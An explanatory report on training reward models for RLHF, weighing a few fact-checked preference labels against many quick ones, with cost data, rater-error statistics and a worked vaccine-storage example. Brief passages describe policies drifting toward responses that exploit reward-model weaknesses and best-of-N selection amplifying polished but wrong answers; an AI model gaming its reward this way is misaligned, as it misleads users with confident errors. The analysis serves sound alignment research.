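# Few verified preference labels or many unverified ones for training reward models

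## Preference labels, verification and the budget question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of their output. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and records which is better, producing a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then use the scores to train or steer the language model, called the policy. They use comparisons because, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

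Reward models are trained on very different amounts of preference data. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Votes are so plentiful because no one has to pay raters to check the answers. A rater who opens the cited sources, runs the code or repeats the calculation before choosing labels more reliably but gets through fewer pairs an hour, so anyone who pays for labels has to decide how much checking to pay for.

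### One pair, two labels

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a chatbot how long a certain vaccine can stay at room temperature before the clinic has to discard it. The answer in response A is 72 hours, with three smooth sentences on why the formulation is stable and a citation to the manufacturer's transport leaflet. The answer in response B is 12 hours, in one rather abrupt sentence with a citation to the storage guide. The leaflet does contain the 72-hour figure, but for sealed vials in a cooled box, and it doesn't cover room temperature. The room-temperature limit in the storage guide is 12 hours.

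A rater who spends half a minute on the two texts will probably choose A, which is fuller, explains itself and cites a source. This label is unverified because the rater only read the responses. Votes, clicks and the choices of an AI judge that sees only the two texts are also unverified. A second rater opens both documents, finds that the leaflet does not support the claim, and chooses B. This is a verified label, which a rater gives after checking the responses' claims, code or calculations against evidence. The terms describe what the rater did, not whether the label is right. A hurried rater who likes short answers would also have chosen B, and a careful one can misread the storage guide.

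Real votes show something close to the first rater's mistake. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people using AI models with web search. In about 800 conversations, they had a language model classify whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Responses with more supported claims tended to win votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but so did responses with more irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes. These are correlations, and voters could also judge responses on other qualities.

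On SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, the raters are researchers with access to the cited papers, and the pattern is different. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, found that raters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. When Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, a response with one standard deviation more citations than the other response was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. The contrast between the platforms is consistent with the idea that checking sources changes labels, but it does not isolate that effect, because raters may not have opened the papers and the platforms also differ in their users and questions.

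### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The function σ is logistic, so a score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so comparisons cannot measure how good a response is in absolute terms. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this point in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

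Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become probable. The loss for one label is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the half-trained model scores A one point above B. It then gives the unverified label (A is better, based on a quick reading) a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31, and a training step on that label widens the gap a little. The same scores give the verified label (B is better) a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31, and a training step on that label narrows the gap, with a push nearly three times as strong.

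A label on a vaccine question also affects how the reward model scores answers on other topics. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues explain that, in the simplest version, this score is a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the text, and developers fit the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. A label for A raises the weight of whatever A has more of, such as length, explanation or the presence of a citation, and the new weights apply to every later prompt. Ordinary preference datasets don't record whether the rater opened the leaflet.

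This sharing of weights is also the only reason the method works. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so any averaging happens across different pairs that share features.

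### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The developer samples N responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change.

This kind of selection can make a rare fault common. Suppose 5% of the policy's answers to the nurse's question resemble response A, and the reward model, trained on too many quick labels, scores such answers above all others. The chance that at least one is among the candidates, and is therefore selected, is 56% with N = 16 and 96% with N = 64.

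The other main use is reinforcement learning, which does change the policy's weights. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally maximise

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the model it started as, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because, without it, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

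The same divergence measures optimisation pressure for both methods. For best-of-N selection, the conventional value is log N − (N − 1)/N, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias also use in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). This gives 1.2 for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192, so each further unit of pressure requires nearly three times as many samples. The comparison between methods is imperfect because, in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N selection both to improve the policy and to degrade it.

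### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

The label error rate, a natural first measure of quality, is the share of labels that differ from what a full and correct check would give. It doesn't capture a distinction that matters more as the data grow.

Random error does not depend on the content of the responses. It happens when a rater clicks the wrong button, loses concentration or mixes up left and right. Systematic error depends on some property of the responses, and the preference for A in the vaccine pair is an example if raters in general favour confident text that looks well sourced. Suppose two sets of 10,000 labels each have an error rate of 20%. In the first set, the errors fall on pairs at random, so a reward model trained on it gets a weaker signal about accuracy, but the signal still favours the more accurate response. In the second set, every error is on a pair in which the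 worse response was more polished. A model trained on those labels learns to give polish a higher score, and another 100,000 labels of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for random errors by raters but not for a bias they all share. Sun and colleagues explain that it assumes each rater compares the true scores, r_A and r_B, plus a personal bias on each response, and that the difference between the two biases is an independent draw from a logistic distribution centred on zero. If all raters also lean by d towards A because it is more fluent, the probability of choosing A becomes σ(r_A − r_B + d). When B is truly better by 2 points, only 12% of raters would choose A without the lean, but 73% would with d = 3. Even with unlimited labels, the fitted model would then put A ahead by 1 point.

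Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for one suspected cause, stress among raters. Effects that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if the raters never influence one another. They do not yet have measurements showing that stress causes such a shift, but the reasoning applies to any bias that raters share.

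Agreement between raters is therefore a poor test of correctness, since three quick readers can all choose A when B is better. Paying for several quick labels on each pair and taking the majority removes individual raters' careless mistakes, but not a bias they share.

Two groups of raters can each be consistent and still disagree with each other, as happened in SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed the ratings in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* and found that one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.01 to 0.07. The experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written the summary, whereas the crowd's varied with the news article and hardly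 at all with the system. The experts had also seen one another's first-round scores, so expertise was not the only difference between the groups, and the data cannot show which group was right. But a buyer who had measured only agreement within the crowd would not have detected the disagreement with the experts.

### Preferences with nothing to verify

If both responses had given the nurse the correct 12 hours, one in a warm tone and one in a dry one, no document could show which was better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer, but notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since one user wants detail that another finds wordy. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow.

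For such pairs the label error rate has no clear meaning, because no full and correct check exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters don't even have a settled preference on questions of value and construct one on the spot. A developer can still impose a standard. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) followed written guidelines on which attributes to favour for each sample instead of giving their own preferences. A supervisor can then check whether a label follows the guidelines, but this does not check whether the response is factually correct.

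Most real comparisons mix checkable facts with matters of taste. In the vaccine pair, the number of hours can be checked, but B's abruptness is a matter of taste. Only 19% of the prompts in Search Arena were plain factual look-ups, though requests for analysis or advice also produce answers full of checkable claims. The checker doesn't have to find a correct answer. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is often only the less bad of two wrong ones, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

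### The budget

A developer with a fixed sum to spend on labels faces this constraint:

total budget = (verified labels × cost of one) + (unverified labels × cost of one)

At invented prices of $10 per verified label and $1 per unverified label, a budget of $100,000 buys 10,000 verified labels, 100,000 unverified ones, or a mix of 5,000 verified and 50,000 unverified. The question is which split produces the best final policy. Actual contracts can be larger. Lambert describes one of about $500,000, with six weeks of deliveries, as small.

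The cost ratio is the cost of a verified label divided by the cost of an unverified one. At a ratio of 10, each verified label uses money that could have bought ten unverified ones. The ratio can be far higher if the unverified labels are votes that already exist, but those votes also use little of the budget.

The value of verification depends on the error rates of both verified and unverified labels. If careful raters are wrong nearly as often as quick ones, checking adds little. It also matters how much of the error is systematic, because collecting more labels reduces the effect of random error but not of a shared bias. The size of the budget matters for the same reason. With a few hundred labels, random error can outweigh a moderate bias, while with a few hundred thousand, the bias may account for most of the remaining error.

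The last quantity is how hard the developer will optimise the policy against the reward model. Aouad and colleagues show that the attainable gain in gold reward, the trusted score an experiment uses in place of true quality, grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the divergence from the starting model, whichever is smaller. A developer therefore gains little from more labels under light optimisation, or from more optimisation with few labels. Their simulated raters made only random errors, if any. When labels share a bias, stronger optimisation also amplifies it, as in the best-of-N example, where a fault in one answer out of twenty came to determine most of the output. A developer who keeps the best of four answers may therefore have reason to divide the same budget differently from one who trains a policy at length against the same reward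 model.

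## What verification costs and how often unverified labels are wrong

Few developers publish what they pay for labels, so real prices to replace the invented $10 and $1 are scarce. But several research teams have recorded how long their raters took, and some have recorded pay and how often raters disagreed. These records give a rough range for the cost ratio and a much rougher one for the label error rate.

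### Two projects that allowed for checking

The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to use a search engine for factual tasks, and they had an AI model run the code for programming tasks. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months.

At 3,000 labels a week, the total comes to between 78,000 and 117,000. Elsewhere the same paper reports fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs, which is compatible with that total, but half a million is probably too high by a factor of four or more. Collecting that many at the same rate would take over three years. The price may also be too low, because several of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay. The weekly output is small for the times given. Even at 5 minutes each, 3,000 pairs take 250 hours, or about 13 hours a week for each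 of 20 people. Either the raters worked part-time or the 5 minutes exclude training, discussion and abandoned pairs.

To build a Chinese benchmark and preference dataset, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025, *CHEEMS*) employed 29 professional annotators with university degrees, who could use any tool for fact-checking. Each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per comparison. Ranking three responses settles three pairs, so each pair took about 4 minutes. How often the annotators looked something up is unknown.

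### The cost ratio

The ratio also depends on how long a rater takes without checking. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed 32 trained annotators on 4,200 judgements of conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators averaged 57 seconds per judgement. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the responses long, a plain choice between two responses took 419 seconds, about seven times as long.

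Checking times vary even more, because projects mean different things by a check:

- Raters for *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's model that answers questions by browsing the web, took about 10 minutes per comparison. In one evaluation, their instructions were to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them.
- For *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark of long answers, raters compared both responses with a reference text that the researchers supplied. This took about 7 minutes and required no searching.
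- *ExpertQA* (2023) recruited people with at least three years' work in a field to assess answers and their evidence, at nearly 14 minutes per answer.
- Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had annotators check every claim in 170 AI responses. There were 11.3 claims per response on average, and each took an annotator about 3 minutes.
- In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators who had to find their own evidence needed over four hours for a document of about 400 words.

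The table gives these times per rater and per pair of responses, with the figure doubled where a project assessed single answers. It also shows each resulting time divided by the short reading time and by the long one.

| Project | What the rater did | Time per pair | Ratio if an unverified label takes 57 seconds | Ratio if it takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Checked facts and code with AI help | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | 0.2 to 5 | Under 0.1 to 0.7 |
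| Wen and colleagues | Ranked responses, free to use any tool | 4 minutes | 4 | 0.6 |
| *LFQA-E* | Compared responses with a supplied reference | 7 minutes | 7 | 1 |
| *WebGPT* | Compared long answers with web sources | 10 minutes | 11 | 1.4 |
| *ExpertQA* | Assessed answers and evidence as an expert | 28 minutes | 29 | 4 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Checked every claim against pre-selected pages | 68 minutes | 71 | 10 |
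| *Factcheck-Bench* | Found evidence and checked every claim | Over 8 hours | Over 500 | Over 68 |

These ratios are only order-of-magnitude estimates. None of the projects timed the same raters on the same pairs with and without checking, so differences in length and difficulty distort every ratio. A ratio below 1 means that one team's pairs were easier than another's, not that checking saves time. For short chat responses, it seems reasonable to guess that a moderate check multiplies the time per pair by 4 to 11. The factor should be lower for long responses, because a few minutes of searching adds proportionally less when a rater has already spent 7 minutes reading.

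Comparing money would be worse, because hourly rates differ widely. *LFQA-E* paid $2 per question, each with four to six comparisons, which is under $4.50 an hour. *ExpertQA* paid $15 an hour plus bonuses. Niwa and colleagues report a cost of about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, or $50 per hour of annotation, which may include more than wages. At $7.50 per claim, checking every claim in a pair of responses costs about $170.

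The cost ratio also changes if the unverified labels come from an AI model. In a worked example with a $50,000 budget, *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes $0.50 for a verified human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering. A verified label therefore costs 10 times as much as a guided AI label and 50 times as much as filtering. The suggested split spends half the budget on 50,000 verified labels and the other half on 500,000 guided AI labels, which leaves nothing for the several million filtered pairs that the plan also includes.

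### What makes checking cheaper

Raters can save the most time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. Only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected did this, and the rest were mostly background. Checking only that quarter would take a rater about 17 minutes per pair instead of 68. In the vaccine example, the rater would look up the number of hours and skip the sentences on the formulation. The rater would then miss errors in the background, and those errors can also mislead readers.

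Annotators in the *Factcheck-Bench* trial spent more time finding evidence than on anything else, especially for unfamiliar topics. Software can do part of this work in advance. Niwa and colleagues gave annotators up to ten pages per claim from approved websites. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowd workers who read AI summaries of the evidence took less time than those who read the evidence itself, and judged about as well.

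*Skywork-Reward-V2* went further and used AI models to judge large batches of responses as correct or incorrect before raters saw them. Raters still read the responses but no longer had to question a model about each one. According to the paper, this made the work drastically faster, but it doesn't report times from before or after the change.

Raters on that project could also discard a pair if they couldn't tell which response was better, and the team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. In some pairs, both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording, so discarding them loses little. But raters may also discard pairs that need an expert, which leaves the reward model without labels for the questions on which a quick reader is least reliable. Some checks are inconclusive even with good preparation. In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, the approved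 pages neither supported nor contradicted 29% of the claims.

### What it costs to know that raters checked

Showing raters an AI verdict saves time, but it also lets them skip the work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* forbade raters to rely entirely on AI models, yet a supervisor who sees only the finished label can't tell whether anyone checked it. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse how an employer can pay for effort it cannot observe.

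In their model, an AI assistant suggests a wrong label with probability p, and a rater who makes effort e notices the mistake with probability q(e). The final label is then correct with probability

1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays R for every correct label. Effort earns the rater something only when the assistant is wrong, so a rater who weighs pay against the cost of effort, c(e), stops at the point where

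R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′ and c′ are the gain in detection and the added cost from a little more effort. The required pay is therefore proportional to 1/p. In a simple case, q(e) = e and effort costs e²/2 dollars. To get the rater to catch half of the assistant's mistakes, the employer must then pay $2.50 per correct label if the assistant errs on 20% of pairs, and $25 if it errs on 2%. Yin and colleagues prove that the pay grows without limit as p approaches zero under any rule based on accuracy alone. This includes random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other raters, because a rater who copies a good assistant does well under both.

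Their solution is for the employer to plant mistakes in the assistant's suggestions on a random share ρ of tasks and pay a bonus b whenever the rater corrects one. For a risk-neutral rater, effort in the simple case becomes ρ × b, however good the assistant is. With planted mistakes on 10% of tasks and a $5 bonus, the rater again catches half of the mistakes, and the expected bonus is only $0.25 per task. Those 10% of tasks produce no new labels, which adds about 11% to the cost of the others. This assumes rational raters who can't recognise the planted mistakes, so these must look like the assistant's own. Old mistakes that raters have already corrected are realistic, but an employer may not have many.

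Auditing labels can take more work than producing them. In Wen and colleagues' procedure, two annotators label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. One team then reviews 30% of the labels and another team reviews a further 30%, with known-answer items mixed into the reviews. If reviewing a label takes as long as giving it, and each review covers 30% of the full dataset, the procedure takes 2.6 times the labour of a single pass. This raises the time per pair from 4 minutes to more than 10, not counting the discussions that settle disagreements.

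Judging an individual rater also takes many checks. If a rater agrees with an expert about 75% of the time, a supervisor must check nearly 290 pairs to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. At *WebGPT*'s 10 minutes per comparison, checking one rater would take the expert about 48 hours.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that expert checks have another weakness, because a careful rater may simply have different preferences from the expert. They propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which can require fewer samples. This should detect inattention, which they model as flipping a coin, but a rater who always chooses the more polished response would pass easily. They also show that the employer's loss from imperfect monitoring depends on how pay is tied to the checks. If pay rises steadily with measured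 quality, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked labels. If raters get a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

### Disagreement between raters

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) write in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 19 to 37% of human preference labels are wrong. They cite this range as background to an experiment in which they add errors themselves, and they take it from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues of MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots. In that study, two people who judged the same pair of answers agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. The 19% and 37% are therefore rates of disagreement between people, and they differ because ties are counted differently.

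The same table lists error rates of 15 to 42% for AI judges and 21 to 37% for reward models. These are mostly rates at which a machine's choice differed from a human label, so they treat human labels as the standard even though another row of the table counts them as unreliable. *How Humans Help LLMs* also mentions error rates above 20% in many datasets, but it cites four of the studies in Gao and colleagues' table, so it adds no independent evidence.

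Disagreement can be higher than the error rate. If two raters each err at random on a share ε of pairs, independently of each other, they disagree whenever exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability

2 × ε × (1 − ε)

A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that each rater is wrong on about 11% of pairs. Disagreement can also be far lower than the error rate, for example when every quick reader chooses response A on the vaccine question.

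*WebGPT* reports agreement rates that make it hard to tell whether labeling errors were independent or shared. Its raters agreed with the researchers on 74% of comparisons and with one another on 73%. If the researchers were always right and the raters erred independently, the raters would be wrong on 26% of comparisons and agree with one another on only about 62% (0.74² + 0.26²). They agreed more often than that, so either the researchers also erred or the raters had some errors in common. The figures would fit if everyone erred independently on about 16% of comparisons, but they would also fit a shared bias.

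Some of the disagreement is not error. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores each person gave to responses to similar prompts in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, which mix ordinary and safety-related questions. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar prompts in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical, and others may reflect unsettled preferences rather than mistakes.

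### Why the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF is probably too high

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the ones that look wrong, though a flagged label may still be correct. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP (a collection based on Reddit votes), 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

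The method may explain much of the contrast. Pan and colleagues use single responses labeled good or bad rather than pairs. Their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs, so they seem to have split each comparison into one good and one bad response. But a comparison doesn't measure absolute quality. The better of two poor answers would be labeled good, and the worse of two excellent ones bad, so a classifier might flag both labels as wrong even though the rater chose correctly. In the three datasets with low rates, each response already had its own score.

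Other figures also suggest that 39% is too high, at least as a rate of random error. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect judge would disagree with 39% of them. Yet Gao and colleagues list an AI judge that disagreed with the labels on only 28% of pairs in Anthropic's data, so the rate of random error can hardly be above 28%. The rate for SHP likewise cannot be 48%, because a reward model there disagreed with the votes on only 26% of pairs. This limit does not apply to systematic error. If the judge and the raters both favour longer answers, they will agree on many wrong labels.

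### Checking the same pairs again

The most direct way to estimate how often unverified labels are wrong is to relabel verified pairs without the checks, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports something close to this. People working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. AI models alone matched it on 75% and 63%, and AI models that saw similar human-labelled examples matched it on 93% and 84%.

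For objective pairs, the 19% mismatch among people is a fair first estimate of their error rate. It could be too high, because some of the verified labels must be wrong. It could also be too low for raters who only read the responses, since people in the comparison couldn't use AI tools but may have been allowed search engines. The 24% for subjective pairs is a weaker estimate of error, because some of those mismatches will be differences in taste. The figures don't show what share of the mismatches is systematic.

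Verified labels also contain errors, but few projects have measured them. Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators judge 50 claims using the same passages as the original annotators, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. They did not test the harder job of finding the right passage. Although Wen and colleagues' annotators had fact-checking tools, 20 to 22% of their comparisons conflicted with the final ranking, compared with 26 to 32% for the AI model GPT-4o. The ranking treats responses as equal when the comparisons contradict one another (A over B, B over C, C over A), so many of these conflicts may be close calls that more checking would not settle.

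## What statistical theory says a label is worth

Ten unverified labels can improve a reward model more than one verified label, even though unverified labels are wrong more often. A developer choosing between them therefore needs to know how many unverified labels are worth one verified label. When errors are random, that number depends mainly on the error rates of the two kinds of label, and unverified labels are often the better value. When raters share a bias, the number also depends on how many labels the developer can afford.

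### The exchange rate under random error

Suppose a clean label would favour response A over response B with probability p, and chance reverses each label with probability e, whatever the responses contain. The recorded label then favours A with probability

q = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With e = 30%, raising p from 50% to 60% raises q only from 50% to 54%. To detect the difference in quality, a developer has to detect a shift of 4 percentage points instead of 10, with nearly the same sampling noise. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so the developer needs (10/4)², or 6.25, times as many. Each noisy label is therefore worth 0.16 clean ones. For any e, the shift is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a label on a close pair is worth (1 − 2e)² clean labels.

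The exact version uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity, here the score difference between A and B. A clean label carries p(1 − p) units of it, and a noisy label carries (1 − 2e)² × p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)). Dividing the second by the first gives

value of a noisy label = (1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

When p is near 50%, so is q, and the last fraction is close to 1. *CoAct* (2026), which trains language models on a mix of clean labels and labels the models generate themselves, derives this result for preference data and proves that (1 − 2e)² is an upper limit for all other pairs.

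A better estimator cannot avoid the extra error that flipped labels cause. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) studied raters who protect their privacy by flipping their own labels with a known probability. For Bradley-Terry scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, they proved a lower bound on the error of any estimator and built one that matches the bound up to a constant factor.

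Now suppose unverified labels have an error rate of 30% and verified labels one of 10%. On close pairs, an unverified label is worth 0.16 clean labels and a verified one 0.64, so one verified label is worth four unverified ones. Verification then pays only if the cost ratio is below 4. At a ratio of 10, a sum that buys 1,000 verified labels (worth 640 clean ones) would also buy 10,000 unverified labels (worth 1,600). In general, verification pays when

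cost ratio < (1 − 2 × verified error rate)² / (1 − 2 × unverified error rate)²

If 19% of unverified labels are wrong, as the relabelled pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest, even a perfect label is worth only 2.6 unverified ones. For a verified label that costs 4 times as much to be worth buying, at least 25% of unverified labels would have to be wrong. If it costs 11 times as much, about 35% would have to be wrong.

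Measured error rates can also overstate e, because the Bradley-Terry model makes even clean labels vary. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 simulated labels from that model without any extra flips, and 33.6% of them differed from the label that the true scores implied. A developer who counts all such mismatches as flips will overestimate e and therefore the value of verification. In the simulation, the gain in reward followed much the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear.

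### Clear pairs

The exchange rate rises when one response is plainly better. If p = 90% and e = 25%, then q = 70%, and a clean label is worth 9.3 noisy ones instead of the 4 that the simple rule gives. A large gap between the responses shows up as few votes for the worse one, and flipped labels obscure this. Noise raises the share of votes for the worse response from 10% to 30%, and three quarters of those noisy votes are flips.

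| Probability that a clean label favours the better response | Labels with 25% error that match one clean label | Labels with 30% error that match one label with 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 77 | 8.8 |

The last column rises more slowly because the better labels contain errors too. These figures are for estimating the size of the gap. A developer who only wants to learn which response is better needs about six labels with 25% error for each clean one when p = 90%.

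Clear pairs change the budget less than the table suggests, because even a clean label gives less information about the score difference when its outcome is predictable. If half the pairs are ties, half have p = 90%, and both halves help estimate the same weights, one verified label with 10% error is worth about 4.3 unverified labels with 30% error.

For a mixed dataset, *CoAct* defines an effective sample size:

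clean labels + noisy labels × (1 − 2e)²

Its self-generated labels agreed with those of GPT-5, which had seen the correct solutions, on 78 to 94% of pairs. If every disagreement was an error, 1,000 such labels are worth at most 310 to 770 clean ones. The paper's guarantee for the final policy uses this maximum as the actual value, so it is too strong for clear pairs.

### More raters per pair or more pairs

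Instead of paying for verification, a developer can ask several quick raters about each pair and take the majority. Suppose each pair has one clean label, and three raters each reverse it independently with probability 30%. The majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

This improves accuracy but uses three labels. On close pairs, the majority vote is worth (1 − 0.432)² = 0.32 clean labels, while three new pairs with one label each are worth 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. Recording whether the vote was unanimous raises its worth from 0.32 to 0.37. It takes nine raters on the same pair to match the accuracy of one verified label with 10% error, but four labels on different pairs provide as much information as that verified label.

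New pairs cost money because someone has to find prompts and generate responses. With these error rates, majority voting is the better use of money only if obtaining a pair costs about as much as labelling it once.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a related result for testing models. A tester has a fixed budget of labels to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers. The tester can collect one label per item, or collect several and use the majority, and then picks the classifier that agrees with more of the test labels. If the budget is large enough, the tester has the best chance of picking the more accurate classifier by labeling more items once each.

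The reason is similar to the calculation above. If each label is correct with probability c, taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected gap between the classifiers' test scores by 1 + 2c(1 − c), which is at most 1.5. To make up for having a third as many items, the gap would have to grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. This comparison uses bounds that may not be tight, so the full proof relies on Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong verdict falls as the test set grows. The theorem does not cover small budgets, but a search over nearly five billion parameter settings found no convincing exception.

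The result applies most directly to comparing two finished reward models on test pairs and does not cover training one. Dorner and Hardt cite mixed evidence on training. Repeated labels helped some decision-tree learners when labels were very noisy, but single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models under realistic noise. Even for testing, they note that several labels per item may be better if unlabelled items are expensive, if the tester needs a classifier's exact accuracy, or if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

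The theorem is also of little use for judging verification, because it defines the truth as the majority view of the whole pool of raters. If 60% of quick raters would choose the wrong response to the vaccine question, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 73%.

### Assumptions that real raters break

The exchange rate rests on several assumptions:

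- **Each pair has a stable preference probability that follows from two scores.** This fails for the raters without a settled preference whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe.
- **The flip rate is the same for every pair.** Pan and colleagues expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the content and on how the two responses relate, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely on close pairs.
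- **Errors are independent of one another.** Raters who trust the same confident tone break this assumption.
- **Labels are right more often than wrong on every pair.** The vaccine pair breaks it if most quick readers choose response A.
- **Verified and unverified labels cover the same kinds of pairs.** This fails if raters who check are allowed to discard difficult pairs.
- **The dataset is large compared with the number of weights to learn, and the features are fixed.** This one concerns the model rather than the raters, and training a whole neural network breaks it.

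An uneven flip rate matters even if every error is random. Suppose 20% of unverified labels are wrong overall. If the errors are spread evenly, a verified label with a 10% error rate is worth only 1.8 unverified ones on close pairs. If instead the easy half of the pairs has no errors and the difficult half has a 40% error rate, a verified label is worth 16 unverified ones on the difficult half and less than one on the easy half. A developer who can tell the halves apart should check only the difficult pairs.

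Difficulty itself has two very different causes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the important difference is hidden. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater chooses A are

log(q / (1 − q)) = lean + attention × (R_A − R_B)

Here R is the value the rater would assign after full deliberation, attention is how strongly a difference in R affects the label, and lean is the effect of habits such as preferring a certain format. When attention is low, the information in a label falls with the square of attention, much as it falls with the square of 1 − 2e under random flips.

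Suppose the correct response is better by 2 points and raters have no lean. With attention at 1, 88% of them choose it, and a majority of three is right about 96% of the time. With attention at 0.1, only 55% choose it, and it takes about 270 raters for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If checking the source raises attention from 0.1 to 1, a verified label on this pair is worth about 90 unverified ones. On a pair whose responses are almost equal, the same check could leave the vote as evenly split as before.

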